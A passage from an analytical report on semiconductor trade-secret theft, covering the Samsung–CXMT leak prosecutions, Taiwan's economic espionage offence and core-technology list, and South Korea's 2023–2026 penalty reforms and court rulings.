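On 22 April 2026, the day before Kim's retrial ended, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison. Yang (2026), in the Reuters report *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, calls him a researcher and puts his income from CXMT at about 2.9 billion won (US$1.96 million) over six years. The court found that he had knowingly used leaked Samsung technology. In his favour, it doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets.

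Jeon had denied everything at the trial, but he changed his account on appeal. In August 2026 he testified that CXMT had lacked basic laboratory facilities at the start and had never planned to do its own research. On 9 September he apologised to Samsung and said he was "100 percent" certain that CXMT's recipe was Samsung's. He reasoned that no company would order 1.5 trillion won of equipment for a production line in one go, as CXMT had in 2018, without a recipe that was sure to work.

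This is useful evidence from an insider, but it is an inference from a purchase, and Jeon was not a process engineer. At a hearing on 1 October he said he knew nothing about the 18-nanometre process itself and had "only suspected" a leak when the number of steps jumped. He had also told the first court that engineers could rebuild such a recipe from memory, but now said this was impossible. He also had a reason to help the prosecution. On 22 October the Seoul High Court cut his sentence to five years, partly because he was testifying in the other CXMT cases and partly because he had gathered investment figures without developing the process himself. Both sides then had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

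As of late September 2026, most of the other defendants were still contesting the charges. They say that they did not know anyone had taken the recipe illegally, and that former Samsung engineers built the process from their combined experience and memory. Prosecutors can cite a comparison that found a 98.2 percent match between CXMT's material and Samsung's, which memory alone would be unlikely to produce across hundreds of steps. But the strength of that evidence depends on what was compared, because two companies that make the same kind of chip on similar machines will share many steps anyway.

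### Why the first conviction took eight years

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | Kim and Jeon present Project Hefei to CXMT's executives |
| September 2016 | Park copies process information into a notebook |
| 2018 | CXMT orders equipment for 1.5 trillion won |
| May–September 2022 | Kim's group takes Eugene Technology's drawings and shares them on his server |
| 2023 | CXMT succeeds in mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM |
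| Spring 2023 | The National Intelligence Service detects signs of a leak, and in May asks prosecutors to investigate |
| 2024 | Prosecutors indict Kim, Bang and others |
| February 2025 | First trial: seven years for Kim, two and a half for Bang |
| 23 July 2025 | Appeal: six years for Kim |
| 2025 | Prosecutors indict ten more people, three of them on 1 October |
| 15 January 2026 | The Supreme Court sends Kim's case back |
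| 22 April 2026 | First trial: seven years for Jeon |
| 23 April 2026 | Retrial: six years and four months for Kim, three extra months for Bang |
| 9 September 2026 | Jeon says in court that CXMT's recipe was Samsung's |
| 22 October 2026 | Appeal: five years for Jeon |

The first conviction came about eight years and five months after Park's notebook, and Jeon's came after nine years and seven months. Most of the delay came before the courts were involved. The intelligence service asked for an investigation after six years and eight months, and the first verdict followed 21 months later. When the investigation began, CXMT had already had the recipe for more than six years, which a faster trial could not have changed.

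Kim was also behind the theft of the furnace drawings. In that case, the request to prosecutors came only a year after the engineers printed the drawings, and according to Biz Hankook the Shanghai project stopped. Earlier detection seems to explain the different outcome, and it depended more on intelligence and a cooperative insider than on the length of prison sentences.

CXMT, which had no product in 2016, grew throughout this period. According to TechSpot, its output rose from 40,000 wafers to 720,000 within a few years, though the article gives no time unit, so these could be monthly, quarterly or annual figures. Its share of the world DRAM market was about 5 percent according to *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출, 고작 징역 6년4개월… 국민 90% “처벌 강화해야* (유, 2026), published in July, and 10 percent according to Tom's Hardware in September. The share is unlikely to have doubled in two months, so the figures probably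 refer to different dates or measure different things.

### What the leak cost Samsung

Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in revenue in 2024 alone. Neither 채 nor VnExpress explains how prosecutors calculated this figure, and prosecutors have an interest in a high number because a larger loss supports a longer sentence. 유 puts the damage to the whole South Korean economy at tens of trillions of won, without saying who made the estimate or how.

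An estimate of Samsung's loss has to compare its actual sales with what it would have sold without the leak. Suppose CXMT sells 10 trillion won of memory in a year and could have made none of it without the leaked process. Its customers would otherwise have bought from several companies. If Samsung had 40 percent of the market, it would have picked up about 4 trillion won of those sales. It might also have charged more with one fewer competitor, which would raise the loss. But Samsung would have had to pay to make the extra chips, so its lost profit would be smaller than its lost revenue. If its factories were already full, it could not have made the extra chips at all.

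The assumption that CXMT could have made nothing without the recipe is the weakest part. Jeon's testimony supports it, and so does the order of the steps, which barely changed after Park joined. The time CXMT needed counts against it. Project Hefei called for production in August 2018, but CXMT did not mass-produce 18-nanometre chips until 2023. Even with the recipe, plenty of money and experienced Samsung engineers, CXMT took about seven years, two more than Samsung had needed to develop the process, so the recipe was evidently not enough by itself.

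CXMT had other sources of knowledge. Prosecutors say it obtained SK hynix's DRAM process, another national core technology, through a subcontractor in June 2020. It could also lawfully use the general skills of the engineers it hired. The leak probably gave CXMT a workable starting point and let it enter the market some years earlier. If so, Samsung's loss is the sales it missed during those years, and that loss stops growing once CXMT would have caught up without help. Nobody has published an estimate of when that would have been.

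The recipe explains even less of CXMT's position in 2026. In October, ZDNet Korea reported a forecast that CXMT's third-quarter revenue would reach 23 trillion won, up about 600 percent from a year earlier. A chip maker can hardly build factories that fast, so much of the increase must come from higher memory prices, which also brought Samsung record profits. South Korean authorities say the leak helped China move towards high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need. That is plausible because the stacks are made of DRAM chips, but joining the chips together takes technology that was not in an 18-nanometre recipe.

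CXMT did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on Jeon's conviction in April 2026. So far, courts have convicted only individuals, whose work for CXMT was mostly long finished. In 2025 the company announced plans to raise 29.5 billion yuan (US$4.33 billion) by selling shares in Shanghai, partly to upgrade its production lines. Legal experts cited by TechSpot think Samsung could pursue CXMT outside the criminal courts by taking the sworn testimony to the United States International Trade Commission, which can block a foreign company's products from the American market.

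## Taiwan's economic espionage offence and its list of technologies

On 20 May 2022 Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, made economic espionage a crime punishable by five to 12 years in prison. The offence covers only trade secrets in technologies on a government list, and the government published no list until December 2023. Prosecutors therefore could not use the offence against the theft of chip secrets for more than a year and a half.

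### What the older law already punished

The legislators took much of the new offence from the Trade Secrets Act. According to the English text from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, that act makes it a crime to obtain a secret by theft, embezzlement, fraud, threats or unauthorised copying, or to use or disclose a secret obtained that way. People who hold a secret lawfully, as most engineers do, may not copy, use or disclose it without permission, and they may not keep it after the owner tells them to delete it. The act also punishes anyone who acquires, uses or discloses a secret knowing that someone else broke these rules.

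An engineer who took a recipe to a Chinese chip maker in 2021 therefore already risked a long prison term and a fine of up to NT$50 million. The recipe's owner could also sue, and a court could award up to three times the proven damage.

According to Po-Chien Chen of Jones Day, the main worry behind the amendment was Chinese recruitment of Taiwanese engineers, some of whom were already working in China. Yang Chung-hsin, a civil servant, agreed about the motive but criticised parts of the amendment in the Taipei Times in June 2022. Neither names a specific theft or estimates Taiwan's losses, so it is hard to tell whether heavier sentences were the right remedy.

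### What prosecutors have to prove

Suppose an engineer at a Taiwanese chip maker copies an etching recipe and gives it to a chip company in China. To convict the engineer of economic espionage, the prosecutor must show that the recipe meets the three conditions for a trade secret, that it belongs to a national core key technology, and that the engineer committed one of the forbidden acts. The official Chinese text of the National Security Act lists these acts in nearly the same words as the older law.

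The prosecutor must then prove whom the engineer was acting for. Article 3 covers acting for foreign countries, mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau or hostile foreign forces, for any organisation that one of them set up or substantially controls, or for anyone they sent. A Chinese state laboratory clearly qualifies. Who controls a company like CXMT, which started with money from local governments, is more open to argument. The article does not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries, so working for a Japanese government agency also counts, but it is not obvious that working for a private Japanese company does.

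If the prosecutor cannot prove the link to a state, they can charge extraterritorial use instead. For that offence, it is enough that the engineer intended to use the secret outside Taiwan, whoever the buyer was. If the technology is not on the list, the prosecutor has to charge the engineer under the Trade Secrets Act.

The new offences are easier to prove in one respect, because Article 3 drops the older law's requirement of an illicit gain or an intent to harm the owner. This partly offsets the double requirement that the prosecutor Liu Yi-chun complained about in 2023, though perhaps not by much, since courts applying South Korea's ordinary trade secret statute rarely acquitted defendants for lack of such a purpose.

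Dropping the requirement also creates a risk for honest employees. An engineer who takes files home to finish some work commits neither new offence, because no foreign state is involved and the engineer doesn't intend to use the files abroad. But an engineer who breaks company rules by emailing a listed recipe to a colleague at the firm's own plant in Japan does intend it to be used abroad. Under the wording of Article 3, that could count as extraterritorial use, which carries a minimum of three years in prison. The article also doesn't specify whether the accused must have known that the technology was on the list.

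### Penalties

| Offence | Additional elements | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft (Trade Secrets Act) | Purpose of illicit gain or harm; complaint by the victim | Up to 5 years | NT$1–10 million |
| Theft for use abroad (Trade Secrets Act) | Purpose of illicit gain or harm; purpose of use outside Taiwan | 1–10 years | NT$3–50 million |
| Extraterritorial use (National Security Act) | Listed technology; intention to use it outside Taiwan | 3–10 years | NT$5–50 million |
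| Economic espionage (National Security Act) | Listed technology; acting for a foreign state or another named beneficiary | 5–12 years | NT$5–100 million |

The higher minimum sentences matter because Taiwanese courts can suspend only prison sentences of two years or less. Someone convicted of economic espionage therefore goes to prison unless the court finds a reason to reduce the term.

The court may add a fine to the prison term but cannot impose a fine instead of prison. TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022), a law firm's summary, states this correctly, but newspapers reported the penalty as prison or a fine. Attempting either new offence is also a crime, so an engineer whom the security department stops halfway through copying is still guilty.

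If an offender's profit exceeds the normal maximum fine, the court may set the fine at two to ten times the profit. The normal maximum for economic espionage is NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million), so someone who earned NT$150 million from it could be fined NT$300 million to NT$1.5 billion. Few engineers earn more than NT$100 million from a theft. Jeon's income from CXMT would have been below that threshold but above the lower one for extraterritorial use.

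The act also gives offenders a reason to confess early. A court may reduce or waive the penalty for offenders who turn themselves in, and must waive it if this leads investigators to accomplices or prevents serious harm to national security. Offenders who are caught first can get a reduction only if they confess during the investigation and again at every level of trial. Jeon, who changed his account only on appeal, would not have qualified for this reduction.

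### When the company pays too

If employees, agents or representatives commit either offence in the course of their work, their company faces a fine in the same range. This mainly threatens the company that receives the secret, since an engineer who steals from an employer is not acting in the course of work for that employer. The company escapes the fine if its legal representative did everything possible to prevent the crime, but the act lists no measures that would be enough. A company that hires from a competitor would presumably cite training, written warnings against bringing files from their old jobs, and checks on what new employees store on its computers.

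The normal maximum fine of NT$100 million is small for a chip maker; Samsung spent over 300 times as much on the process that reached CXMT. A fine based on profit could be large enough to hurt, but it's unclear whether a company can receive one, because the clause on companies refers to the fines in the first three paragraphs of Article 8 and the rule on profits is in the fourth. Prosecutors first charged a company under the act over chip secrets on 2 December 2025, when they indicted the Taiwanese unit of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, according to The New York Times' *Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets*.

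### The court and its secrets

Trials for both offences begin in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, which also hears any related charges that would normally start in the High Court, such as some spying offences. The Taipei Times reported that in April 2023 the legislature amended the court's statute to match, and also gave the court jurisdiction over first trials for ordinary trade secret theft.

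A company that reports a theft also risks exposing the secret to the suspects' lawyers and expert witnesses. Prosecutors can therefore order anyone with access to the investigation not to disclose or misuse what they learn. Breaking such an order in an economic espionage case carries up to five years in prison, even if the breach happens abroad.

### The arguments of 2022

Supporters presented the law partly as a way to win the trust of other countries. Chao Tien-lin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, said it would make Taiwan "a model student in a clean supply chain system", the Taipei Times reported after the vote. He argued that a country able to protect business secrets belonged in groups such as the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American-led trade initiative. According to the law firm Lee and Li, the law's purpose was to keep Taiwan's high-tech industries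 competitive and stop their core technologies from leaving the country.

The bargain seemed good for chip makers in theory, because it brought heavier penalties for people who stole from them and they gave up little in return.

However, heavier penalties only help if prosecutors use them. Chiang Yung-chang, another legislator from the governing party, said that prosecutors sometimes deferred prosecution or accepted plea bargains because large companies were difficult to deal with. The amendment did not obviously address this problem.

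Opposition legislators worried about how the law would define "core". Chang Chi-lu of the Taiwan People's Party wanted a careful definition that balanced security against industrial development. Chiu Hsien-chih of the New Power Party agreed and objected to a clause that lets courts set up special tribunals for these cases. He thought the clause might conflict with the principle that nobody should choose the judge for a particular case.

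Yang expected the uncertainty to drive investment away, since companies might move their investment offshore before the government lists their technologies if it alone decides which ones are core. Yang also thought that staff at joint ventures with Chinese partners would worry about whether they were working for a "Chinese company", and that travel limits on people in government-funded projects would make firms less willing to take public money.

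The National Security Act punishes theft and does not restrict an owner's own transfers, so the fear about investment seems overstated for this act. When the first list appeared, the economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, said it would not affect the chip makers' existing investments in China (Chuang and Lin, *Taiwan chip foundries' existing China investment not affected*). She also expected little effect on suppliers (Focus Taiwan, *IC tech controls unlikely to affect Taiwanese suppliers*, 2023). Still, a company could not know in 2022 whether the government would later attach other restrictions to the same list.

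Yang's doubts about deterrence are more convincing. A rich employer can pay an engineer enough to move abroad permanently with the whole family, and a criminal penalty in Taiwan then has little force. Park's disappearance has similarly kept him out of reach of the South Korean courts. Yang also pointed out that a university post can serve as a stop between employers. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, began lecturing in 2010 at a South Korean university with ties to Samsung and joined Samsung the next year. Yang preferred to give engineers less reason to leave by improving pay and working conditions in Taiwan.

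Other critics thought the law did too little. According to the Taipei Times, the law professor Lin Yu-hsiung said at the 2023 conference where Liu spoke that the amendment missed some possible violations, and he called for a separate statute.

### How the government makes the list

The act defines "core" technology partly by the damage that a leak would do. The technology must also either need control because of international agreements, national defence or the protection of critical infrastructure, or be able to give Taiwan a leading technology or greatly strengthen an important industry. Almost any successful export industry could argue that its technology meets this test, so the choice of technologies for the list matters more than the test.

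The *Regulations on the Designation of National Core Critical Technologies*, which the National Science and Technology Council issued on 26 April 2023, set out the procedure. Government bodies that fund research must regularly check whether any of it should be on the list. An office within the council can also make proposals. Each proposal must describe the technology, explain how it passes the test and include the views of industry and researchers. A panel of five to 11 experts then reviews it.

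The proposals go to a review council of 21 to 27 members, chaired by the head of the science council. Its members come from research agencies, universities, industry, and the defence, intelligence and justice authorities. The review council decides by majority vote, and members must withdraw when they or their close relatives have an interest in the outcome. The Executive Yuan then announces the technology and names the government body responsible for it.

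Official notes to the regulations cite South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Committee as a model. Taiwan divides the power a little more than South Korea does, because the head of the science council chairs the review but the cabinet makes the announcement.

The responsible body must review its entries every year and help companies work out what those entries cover. An owner can also ask for a change. These measures partly answer the complaint about vague scope, but the regulations do not make the official advice binding on a court. South Korean courts have treated similar rulings as mere opinions.

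### Eighteen months without a list

| Date | Event | Technologies on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2022 | The Legislative Yuan passes the amendment | None |
| 26 April 2023 | The science council issues the rules for making the list | None |
| 5 December 2023 | The government publishes the first list | 22 |
| 11 December 2023 | Both offences take effect | 22 |
| 31 December 2024 | First expansion | 32 |
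| 13 February 2026 | Second expansion | 42 |
| 11 November 2026 | The science council publishes a draft | 46 proposed |

The amendment left its starting date to the Executive Yuan, which waited for the list. Eleven months passed before there were rules for drawing up the list, and the first list took another seven. The delay led the Taiwan Statebuilding Party, a small pro-independence party, to hold a news conference demanding that the government put the law into effect, as Chung reported in *Economic spies may face up to 12 years in prison*. The offences took effect on 11 December 2023, according to a Taipei Times editorial.

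The delay had a lasting effect because Taiwan cannot apply a new criminal offence to earlier conduct. If an engineer took an advanced chip recipe to China in the summer of 2023, prosecutors can use only the Trade Secrets Act, even if investigators discover the theft years later. The same applies to every addition to the list. Stealing a quantum computing secret in November 2024, a month before the government listed its first quantum technologies, would not have been economic espionage.

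### What is on it

The first 22 technologies came from defence, space, agriculture, semiconductors and information security. Chung counted eight in the space industry. The chip entries covered manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below, and advanced packaging, which joins different kinds of chips into one unit. They also covered the chemicals, materials and equipment involved, according to the Taipei Times, so the law can protect a supplier's secrets as well as a chip maker's. The defence entries included a type of military radar for drones and missiles.

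Chambers reports that the ten technologies added on 31 December 2024 were in space, quantum technology, semiconductors and energy, and included the design of chips for AI computing. According to Liao, Jen and colleagues (2026) in *Corporate M and A 2026*, the list next expanded on 13 February 2026, to 42 items. The patent lawyer Chang had already counted 42 at the end of November 2025, perhaps by including a draft. The 2024 additions had also become public before their formal announcement, in Chuang and Hsiao's *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*. If a theft takes place after an addition becomes public but before it is formally announced, the date of the formal announcement determines whether the addition applies.

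On 11 November 2026 the science council proposed adding four technologies to the list and changing six existing entries. According to 師瑞德 (2026), a reporter for the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, the draft covers semiconductors, AI, space, defence, drones and biotechnology, and the council expected to complete it by the end of the year. 台灣大紀元's *國科會擴大核心技術列管* (2026) reports that one of the new entries is low-orbit satellite communication. Once the government announces the final version, a companion regulation will give agencies three months to check the projects they fund against it. More researchers may then need permission to travel to China.

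## South Korea's tougher penalties and new court rulings, 2023–2026

South Korea's act was 17 years old when Taiwan published its first list in December 2023, but South Korean courts were acquitting about three in ten defendants under the act and sending only about one in ten to prison. Between 2024 and 2026, the country replaced its sentencing guidelines, amended the act and widened the crime of espionage. The Supreme Court also made several rulings in the prosecutors' favour, one of which may matter more than any of the new statutes.

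| Change | In force | Weakness it was meant to cure |
|---|---|---|
| New sentencing guidelines | 1 July 2024 | Judges used lenient ranges written for ordinary trade secret theft |
| Amended Industrial Technology Protection Act | 22 July 2025 | Purpose was hard to prove, leakers could earn more than the maximum fine, and brokers escaped |
| Amended Criminal Act | 13 September 2026 | Espionage charges generally covered only spying for North Korea |

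### The sentencing guidelines

In March 2024 the Supreme Court's Sentencing Commission adopted guidelines that treat leaks of national core technology as a separate and more serious category. The recommended maximum for the worst leaks abroad is now 18 years in prison, up from nine. A clean record is no longer one of the main reasons for suspending a sentence, because engineers who leak technology almost always have one.

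The guidelines cover cases that prosecutors bring to court from 1 July 2024, even if the leak happened earlier. They can therefore take effect much faster than an amendment to the act, which applies only to later conduct. They don't bind judges, but a judge who departs from them must give reasons. Prosecutors indicted Jeon in 2025 over events that began in 2016, so the guidelines presumably applied to him. He was eventually sentenced to five years.

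### The amendments of July 2025

The maximum fine for leaking a national core technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, and the maximum for other industrial technology doubled to 3 billion. Courts can also award victims up to five times their damage instead of three, according to Financial News' *National Core Technology Leakage Fine 1.5 Billion → 6.5 Billion* (2025). While the bill was before the National Assembly, Jon Woo-jung, an assistant professor at the science university KAIST, thought the higher fine was meant to exceed anything a thief could gain, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to toughen penalties for technology theft*. Three of the CXMT defendants allegedly earned 1.5 to 3 billion won each, at least as much as the old maximum fine.

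But courts were already setting fines far below the old cap, and a higher cap makes little difference when fines are that low. Kim was fined 200 million won in the CXMT case. In May 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung Display employee to five years in prison and a fine of 50 million won for taking national core technology to China, as reported in Financial News' *Former Samsung Display Employee Sentenced for Diverting National Core Technology to China* (2025). Confiscation seems to have taken more from offenders so far. In 2024 the police recovered 6.5 billion won, including salaries and living expenses that leakers had received.

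The second change is that the heavier penalties for leaks abroad now apply if the accused knew the technology would be used there. Before July 2025, they applied only if that use was the accused's purpose. Suppose an engineer sells drawings of an etching machine to a consultant in Seoul, knowing that the consultant works for a Chinese factory. Under the old wording, but not the new, the engineer could argue that the purpose was money and that where the drawings went was the consultant's business.

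The engineer who was acquitted after taking a customer's data to colleagues in Israel would also be in a weaker position today. The engineer plainly knew that people in Israel would use the data, so one of the two obstacles to conviction would be gone. A conviction would still not be certain, because prosecutors might also have to show that the engineer knew of some harm or improper gain. The amendment also removed the need to prove intent to cause harm when someone keeps files after the owner has asked for them back.

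The third change makes it a crime to introduce, broker or induce a leak. A recruiter can do more damage than an engineer who copies a file, even without handling any files. In a 2024 case, police arrested 15 people over the leak of a 20-nanometre chip process and the movement of more than 200 developers abroad, which required someone to recruit them. Recruiting engineers remains legal in itself, so prosecutors must connect the broker with a leak. Under the amendment, they do not also have to prove that the broker sought an improper profit or knew of the harm to the owner.

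### Espionage for countries other than North Korea

Until September 2026, prosecutors could generally charge people with espionage only for helping North Korea. *Ruling party proposes expanding spy law beyond 'enemy state'* (Lee, 2026) describes an amendment to the Criminal Act as an attempt to close this loophole. The National Assembly passed the amendment on 26 February 2026, and it took effect on 13 September. According to Yoon & Yang's *Espionage Law Amendment in 70 Years* (2026), the new Article 98-2 applies to anyone who collects or discloses state secrets under the direction of a foreign state or an equivalent organisation. The older offence of spying for an enemy state remains.

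AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026), a Reuters report, says the new article covers all foreign countries, but Yoon & Yang write that Article 104 excludes activities involving allies. Reuters is probably right. Article 104 has traditionally extended this chapter of the code to acts *against* an ally, so an exception there would most naturally mean that the new offence does not cover stealing an ally's secrets, but still covers passing South Korean secrets to the United States.

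Several reports also misstated the penalty, or at least made it sound more specific than it is. The News International's *South Korea expands espionage law* (2026) gives prison terms of 30 years. Article 98-2 sets a minimum of three years and no maximum. The 30-year figure almost certainly comes from Article 42 of the Criminal Act, which caps ordinary fixed prison terms at 30 years for any crime. The range is therefore three to 30 years, before any increase for repeat or multiple offences.

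The Industrial Technology Protection Act also sets a three-year minimum prison term and no maximum for leaking a national core technology abroad, so the same general limit applies and the range is the same. The espionage amendment therefore did not raise the prison term for technology on the list. The act also adds a compulsory fine.

Espionage is also harder to prove. If an engineer took an 18-nanometre memory recipe to a Chinese company in 2027, prosecutors using the Industrial Technology Protection Act would have to show that the recipe was a listed technology, that the engineer leaked it, and that the engineer knew of its use abroad. For espionage, they would have to show that the recipe was a state secret and that a foreign state or equivalent organisation directed the engineer. A company that received money from a Chinese city government might or might not count as such an organisation.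 When the technology is listed, prosecutors have little reason to take on this extra work unless they want the indictment to label the crime as espionage.

The new offence could make more difference for technology that is not on the list, because the maximum sentence for leaking other industrial technology abroad is 15 years. Its effect depends largely on the meaning of "state secret", which the Criminal Act does not define. In 1997 the Supreme Court described it, under a different statute, as information that is not publicly known, has real value as a secret and could endanger national security if disclosed. Yoon & Yang think this could include industrial technology and even private trade secrets, but expect courts to require information about as important as a listed technology. If they are right, the espionage offence will mostly apply to leaks that the older act already covers.

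The amendment has only a small effect on sentences, but it worries multinational companies. The law firm Yoon & Yang warns that a routine technical report to a foreign head office could look like disclosure for a foreign entity's benefit, and advises companies to tighten their rules on what they share. The firm has a commercial interest in giving this advice, but the National Intelligence Service has announced that it will treat unauthorised disclosure of sensitive information as serious espionage, which gives cautious companies a reason to follow it.

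### What counts as protected technology

Two court rulings in 2026 depended on whether an official notice covered the stolen technology. Both concerned "advanced technology", which the industry ministry lists separately from national core technology. The act also protects advanced technology, but with lighter penalties.

A Samsung Engineering employee managed the construction of systems that produce ultrapure water, which chip factories use to rinse wafers because even tiny impurities can spoil a circuit. Before leaving in 2019, the employee printed design templates, control algorithms and equipment specifications or emailed them to a personal account, then took them to Jinsemi, a Chinese semiconductor consulting firm. The first two courts sentenced the employee to three years in prison for leaking trade secrets and breach of trust, but acquitted the employee of violating the Industrial Technology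 Protection Act.

The acquittal depended on the term "fresh water" in a ministry notice of June 2015, which listed fresh water technology under plant engineering. The lower courts took this to mean only technology that turns seawater into fresh water. They decided that the notice did not include ultrapure water systems, which start with industrial water that is already fresh. On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal. It read the term to include systems that treat fresh water as well as systems that produce it, in light of the purposes of the act and of the Industrial Development Act, under which the ministry issues the notice. Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies as a National* (2026) suggests that the technology's practical value and economic importance also influenced the judges. The case went back to the Seoul Central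 District Court for a new decision on this charge.

A year earlier, in 대법원's *2024도21051* (2025), the same division of the court had stressed that judges must read criminal provisions strictly and may not broaden them against a defendant. The two rulings are compatible if "fresh water" naturally includes industrial water, which it arguably does. But an engineer who looked up the 2015 notice would have found the term in a list about plant engineering, with no mention of chip factories. The ruling protects technology owners when notices are badly drafted, but it can disadvantage employees who try to work out what those notices mean.

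A former SK hynix employee benefited from the limits of a notice. While working at the company's Shanghai office, he received job offers from Chinese firms including HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. He downloaded documents about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in phone cameras, and printed or photographed them, according to The Express Tribune's *Former SK Hynix employee jailed for leaking information to a Chinese firm* (2026). He took 170 items and put some of their contents in a résumé he sent to a Chinese company in 2022.

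In August 2026 the Seoul High Court upheld a former SK hynix employee's 18-month sentence. Both courts convicted him of leaking trade secrets but acquitted him under the Industrial Technology Protection Act because they did not consider the image sensor technology to be "advanced technology", according to 최's *'이직하려 中 회사에 기술 유출' 하이닉스 전 직원, 항소심도 징역 1.6년* (2026). Part of the dispute concerned hybrid bonding, a way of joining two chips directly through tiny metal contacts. The appeal judges thought they had to decide its status as of the time of the offence, according to 서울신문's *중국이 무섭게 추격하는데…SK하이닉스 비밀 빼낸 전 직원의 형량* (2026).

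The appeal court said that light punishment would let foreign competitors take South Korean technology under the pretence of hiring talent. It then left the sentence at 18 months, because SK hynix had recovered most of the material and the employee had admitted the charges and deposited 10 million won for the company. The case shows that a notice matters a great deal to the charge but may have little effect on the sentence. Even if the employee had been convicted under the act, he might well have received 18 months for taking 170 secrets and giving a few of them to a competitor, as long as the technology was not on the national core list.

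### What counts as a secret

When the charge under the act fails, prosecutors rely instead on the ordinary trade secret statute, as they did in both of these cases. Defendants charged under that statute used to be acquitted most often because the owner had protected the secret poorly. A Supreme Court ruling reported on 1 December 2026 makes this defence much weaker.

The defendant worked for the Chinese subsidiary of a South Korean chip parts maker and joined a Chinese competitor in March 2025. He took a USB drive with data on a heat treatment process. After he left, former colleagues sent him five more documents over WeChat, covering production volumes, the order of the process steps, and the causes and rates of defects. Nearly every employee except manual workers could open the documents on the company's internal network, and nobody had marked them as secret. The first court convicted him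 on all charges and sentenced him to two and a half years. The appeal court acquitted him of the charges over the WeChat documents and cut his sentence to two years and four months.

Busan Ilbo's *반도체 영업자료 중국 경쟁사에 유출* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court sent the case back. The court noted that the legislature had twice relaxed the statute's wording. Owners once had to keep information secret through "considerable" effort, later through "reasonable" effort, and now need only have managed it as a secret. In the court's view, the company had met this standard because only staff could log in, printouts carried watermarks, and the system recorded who viewed each document, when and how often. The company also had a business reason to give many people access, and employees in such a technical industry could see what the information was worth.

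The ruling probably helps prosecutors more than the new rules on intent do, since courts applying this statute rarely acquitted anyone for lack of an improper purpose. It also suits the way companies work, because a factory cannot run if its engineers can't read the defect reports. But employees lose a useful signal, since someone who keeps a copy of an unlabelled document that thousands of colleagues can open may honestly not realise that it is a trade secret.

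The Supreme Court has also limited how prosecutors can use new offences. *2025도21522* (대법원, 2026), decided on 30 April, concerned two men who had kept a company's secrets about hydrogen fuel cells, one of them to build production equipment for China. One had promised in December 2017 to return or delete everything, and the company had told the other to delete the files in January 2019. Keeping secrets after a request to return or delete them became a crime on 9 July 2019, and both men still had the files months later.

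The lower court convicted the defendants because it held that the crime continued as long as they kept the files. The Supreme Court disagreed because the crime requires a request to delete the files, and there was no evidence of a request after 9 July 2019. A second request after that date would apparently have been enough. The ruling concerned the ordinary trade secret statute, but the same reasoning could apply to the July 2025 amendments, so companies that made such requests to former employees before then would be wise to repeat them.

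### Have sentences risen?

The police sent prosecutors 27 cases of technology leaks abroad in 2024, the most since their National Investigation Headquarters opened in 2021. China was the destination in 20 cases and the United States in three. Nine cases concerned semiconductors and eight displays. There were eight cases in the first half of 2025, well below the 2024 rate, but the police started a 100-day crackdown on 24 July. In August 2026, 조 reported a 45 percent rise in technology leak crime. These counts reflect police effort as well as the number of leaks.

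A good test of whether courts have become stricter would compare the share of all defendants who went to prison after July 2024 with the one-tenth who did in 2016–2023. Individual cases are weaker evidence, because newspapers are more likely to report a long prison term than a suspended one.

| Case | Latest ruling | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Semes, wafer-cleaning equipment | Appeal, early 2024 | 10 years |
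| Samsung Display, display technology | First trial, May 2025 | 5 years |
| Kim, Samsung memory process | Retrial, April 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
| Samsung Engineering, ultrapure water | Sent back by the Supreme Court, May 2026 | 3 years before the ruling |
| SK hynix, image sensors | Appeal, August 2026 | 1 year 6 months |
| Jeon, Samsung memory process | Appeal, October 2026 | 5 years |
| Chip parts maker, heat treatment | Sent back by the Supreme Court, reported December 2026 | 2 years 4 months before the ruling |

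Sentences for the largest thefts seem to have risen. In July 2022, the head of a supplier that had stolen technology from Semes received 18 months, while the ten-year term in the table, reported by The Korea Times, was for one of two brothers accused of passing the company's technology to a Chinese firm. The new guidelines cannot have caused the ten-year term, which came before them. The three shortest terms in the table would all have fit within the old guidelines' standard range of one to three and a half years. Courts had convicted those defendants only of breach of trust and violating ordinary trade secret law, so their terms give little idea of how judges now sentence leaks of listed technology.

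Appeal courts have reduced some sentences and increased others. The Seoul High Court cut Jeon's term by two years. In June 2026, an appeal court upheld prison terms for a group that had given a Chinese company secrets about wafer polishing and increased the accomplices' sentences, 서울신문 reported. The former researcher in that case had acted after missing a promotion.

### The plan of October 2026

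The government still considered the penalties too weak. On 19 October 2026 the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, presented a plan to the Industrial Technology Protection Committee. It included support for higher sentencing guidelines and for the first guidelines on fines, which might lead judges to start using the higher caps. The plan would also widen confiscation and set minimum damages at the victim's development costs.

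The rule on damages would matter mainly against companies. Samsung spent about 550 times as much on its 18-nanometre process as Jeon earned at CXMT, and no engineer could pay that much. But a Chinese company with no assets in South Korea could ignore the judgment.

Other parts of the plan address weaknesses that heavier sentences do not fix. 주 (2026), in *국가핵심기술 심사대상 해외법인 매각·철수, 외국인 M&A 확대*, reports that the ministry wants the power to order companies to fix security failures, when previously it could only recommend that they do so. It would also review foreign takeovers made through South Korean entities and the sale or closure of overseas subsidiaries. Judges could ask the ministry during a trial whether something counts as industrial technology. That could have shortened the argument about fresh water, although the ministry would be interpreting its own notice for a court trying someone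 under that notice.

None of these measures was law when the minister presented them. The government planned to introduce bills in October amending the Industrial Technology Protection Act and a related act on strategic industries. It also planned to include the measures in a wider protection plan due by the end of 2026, a year ahead of schedule.

### The dispute over severity

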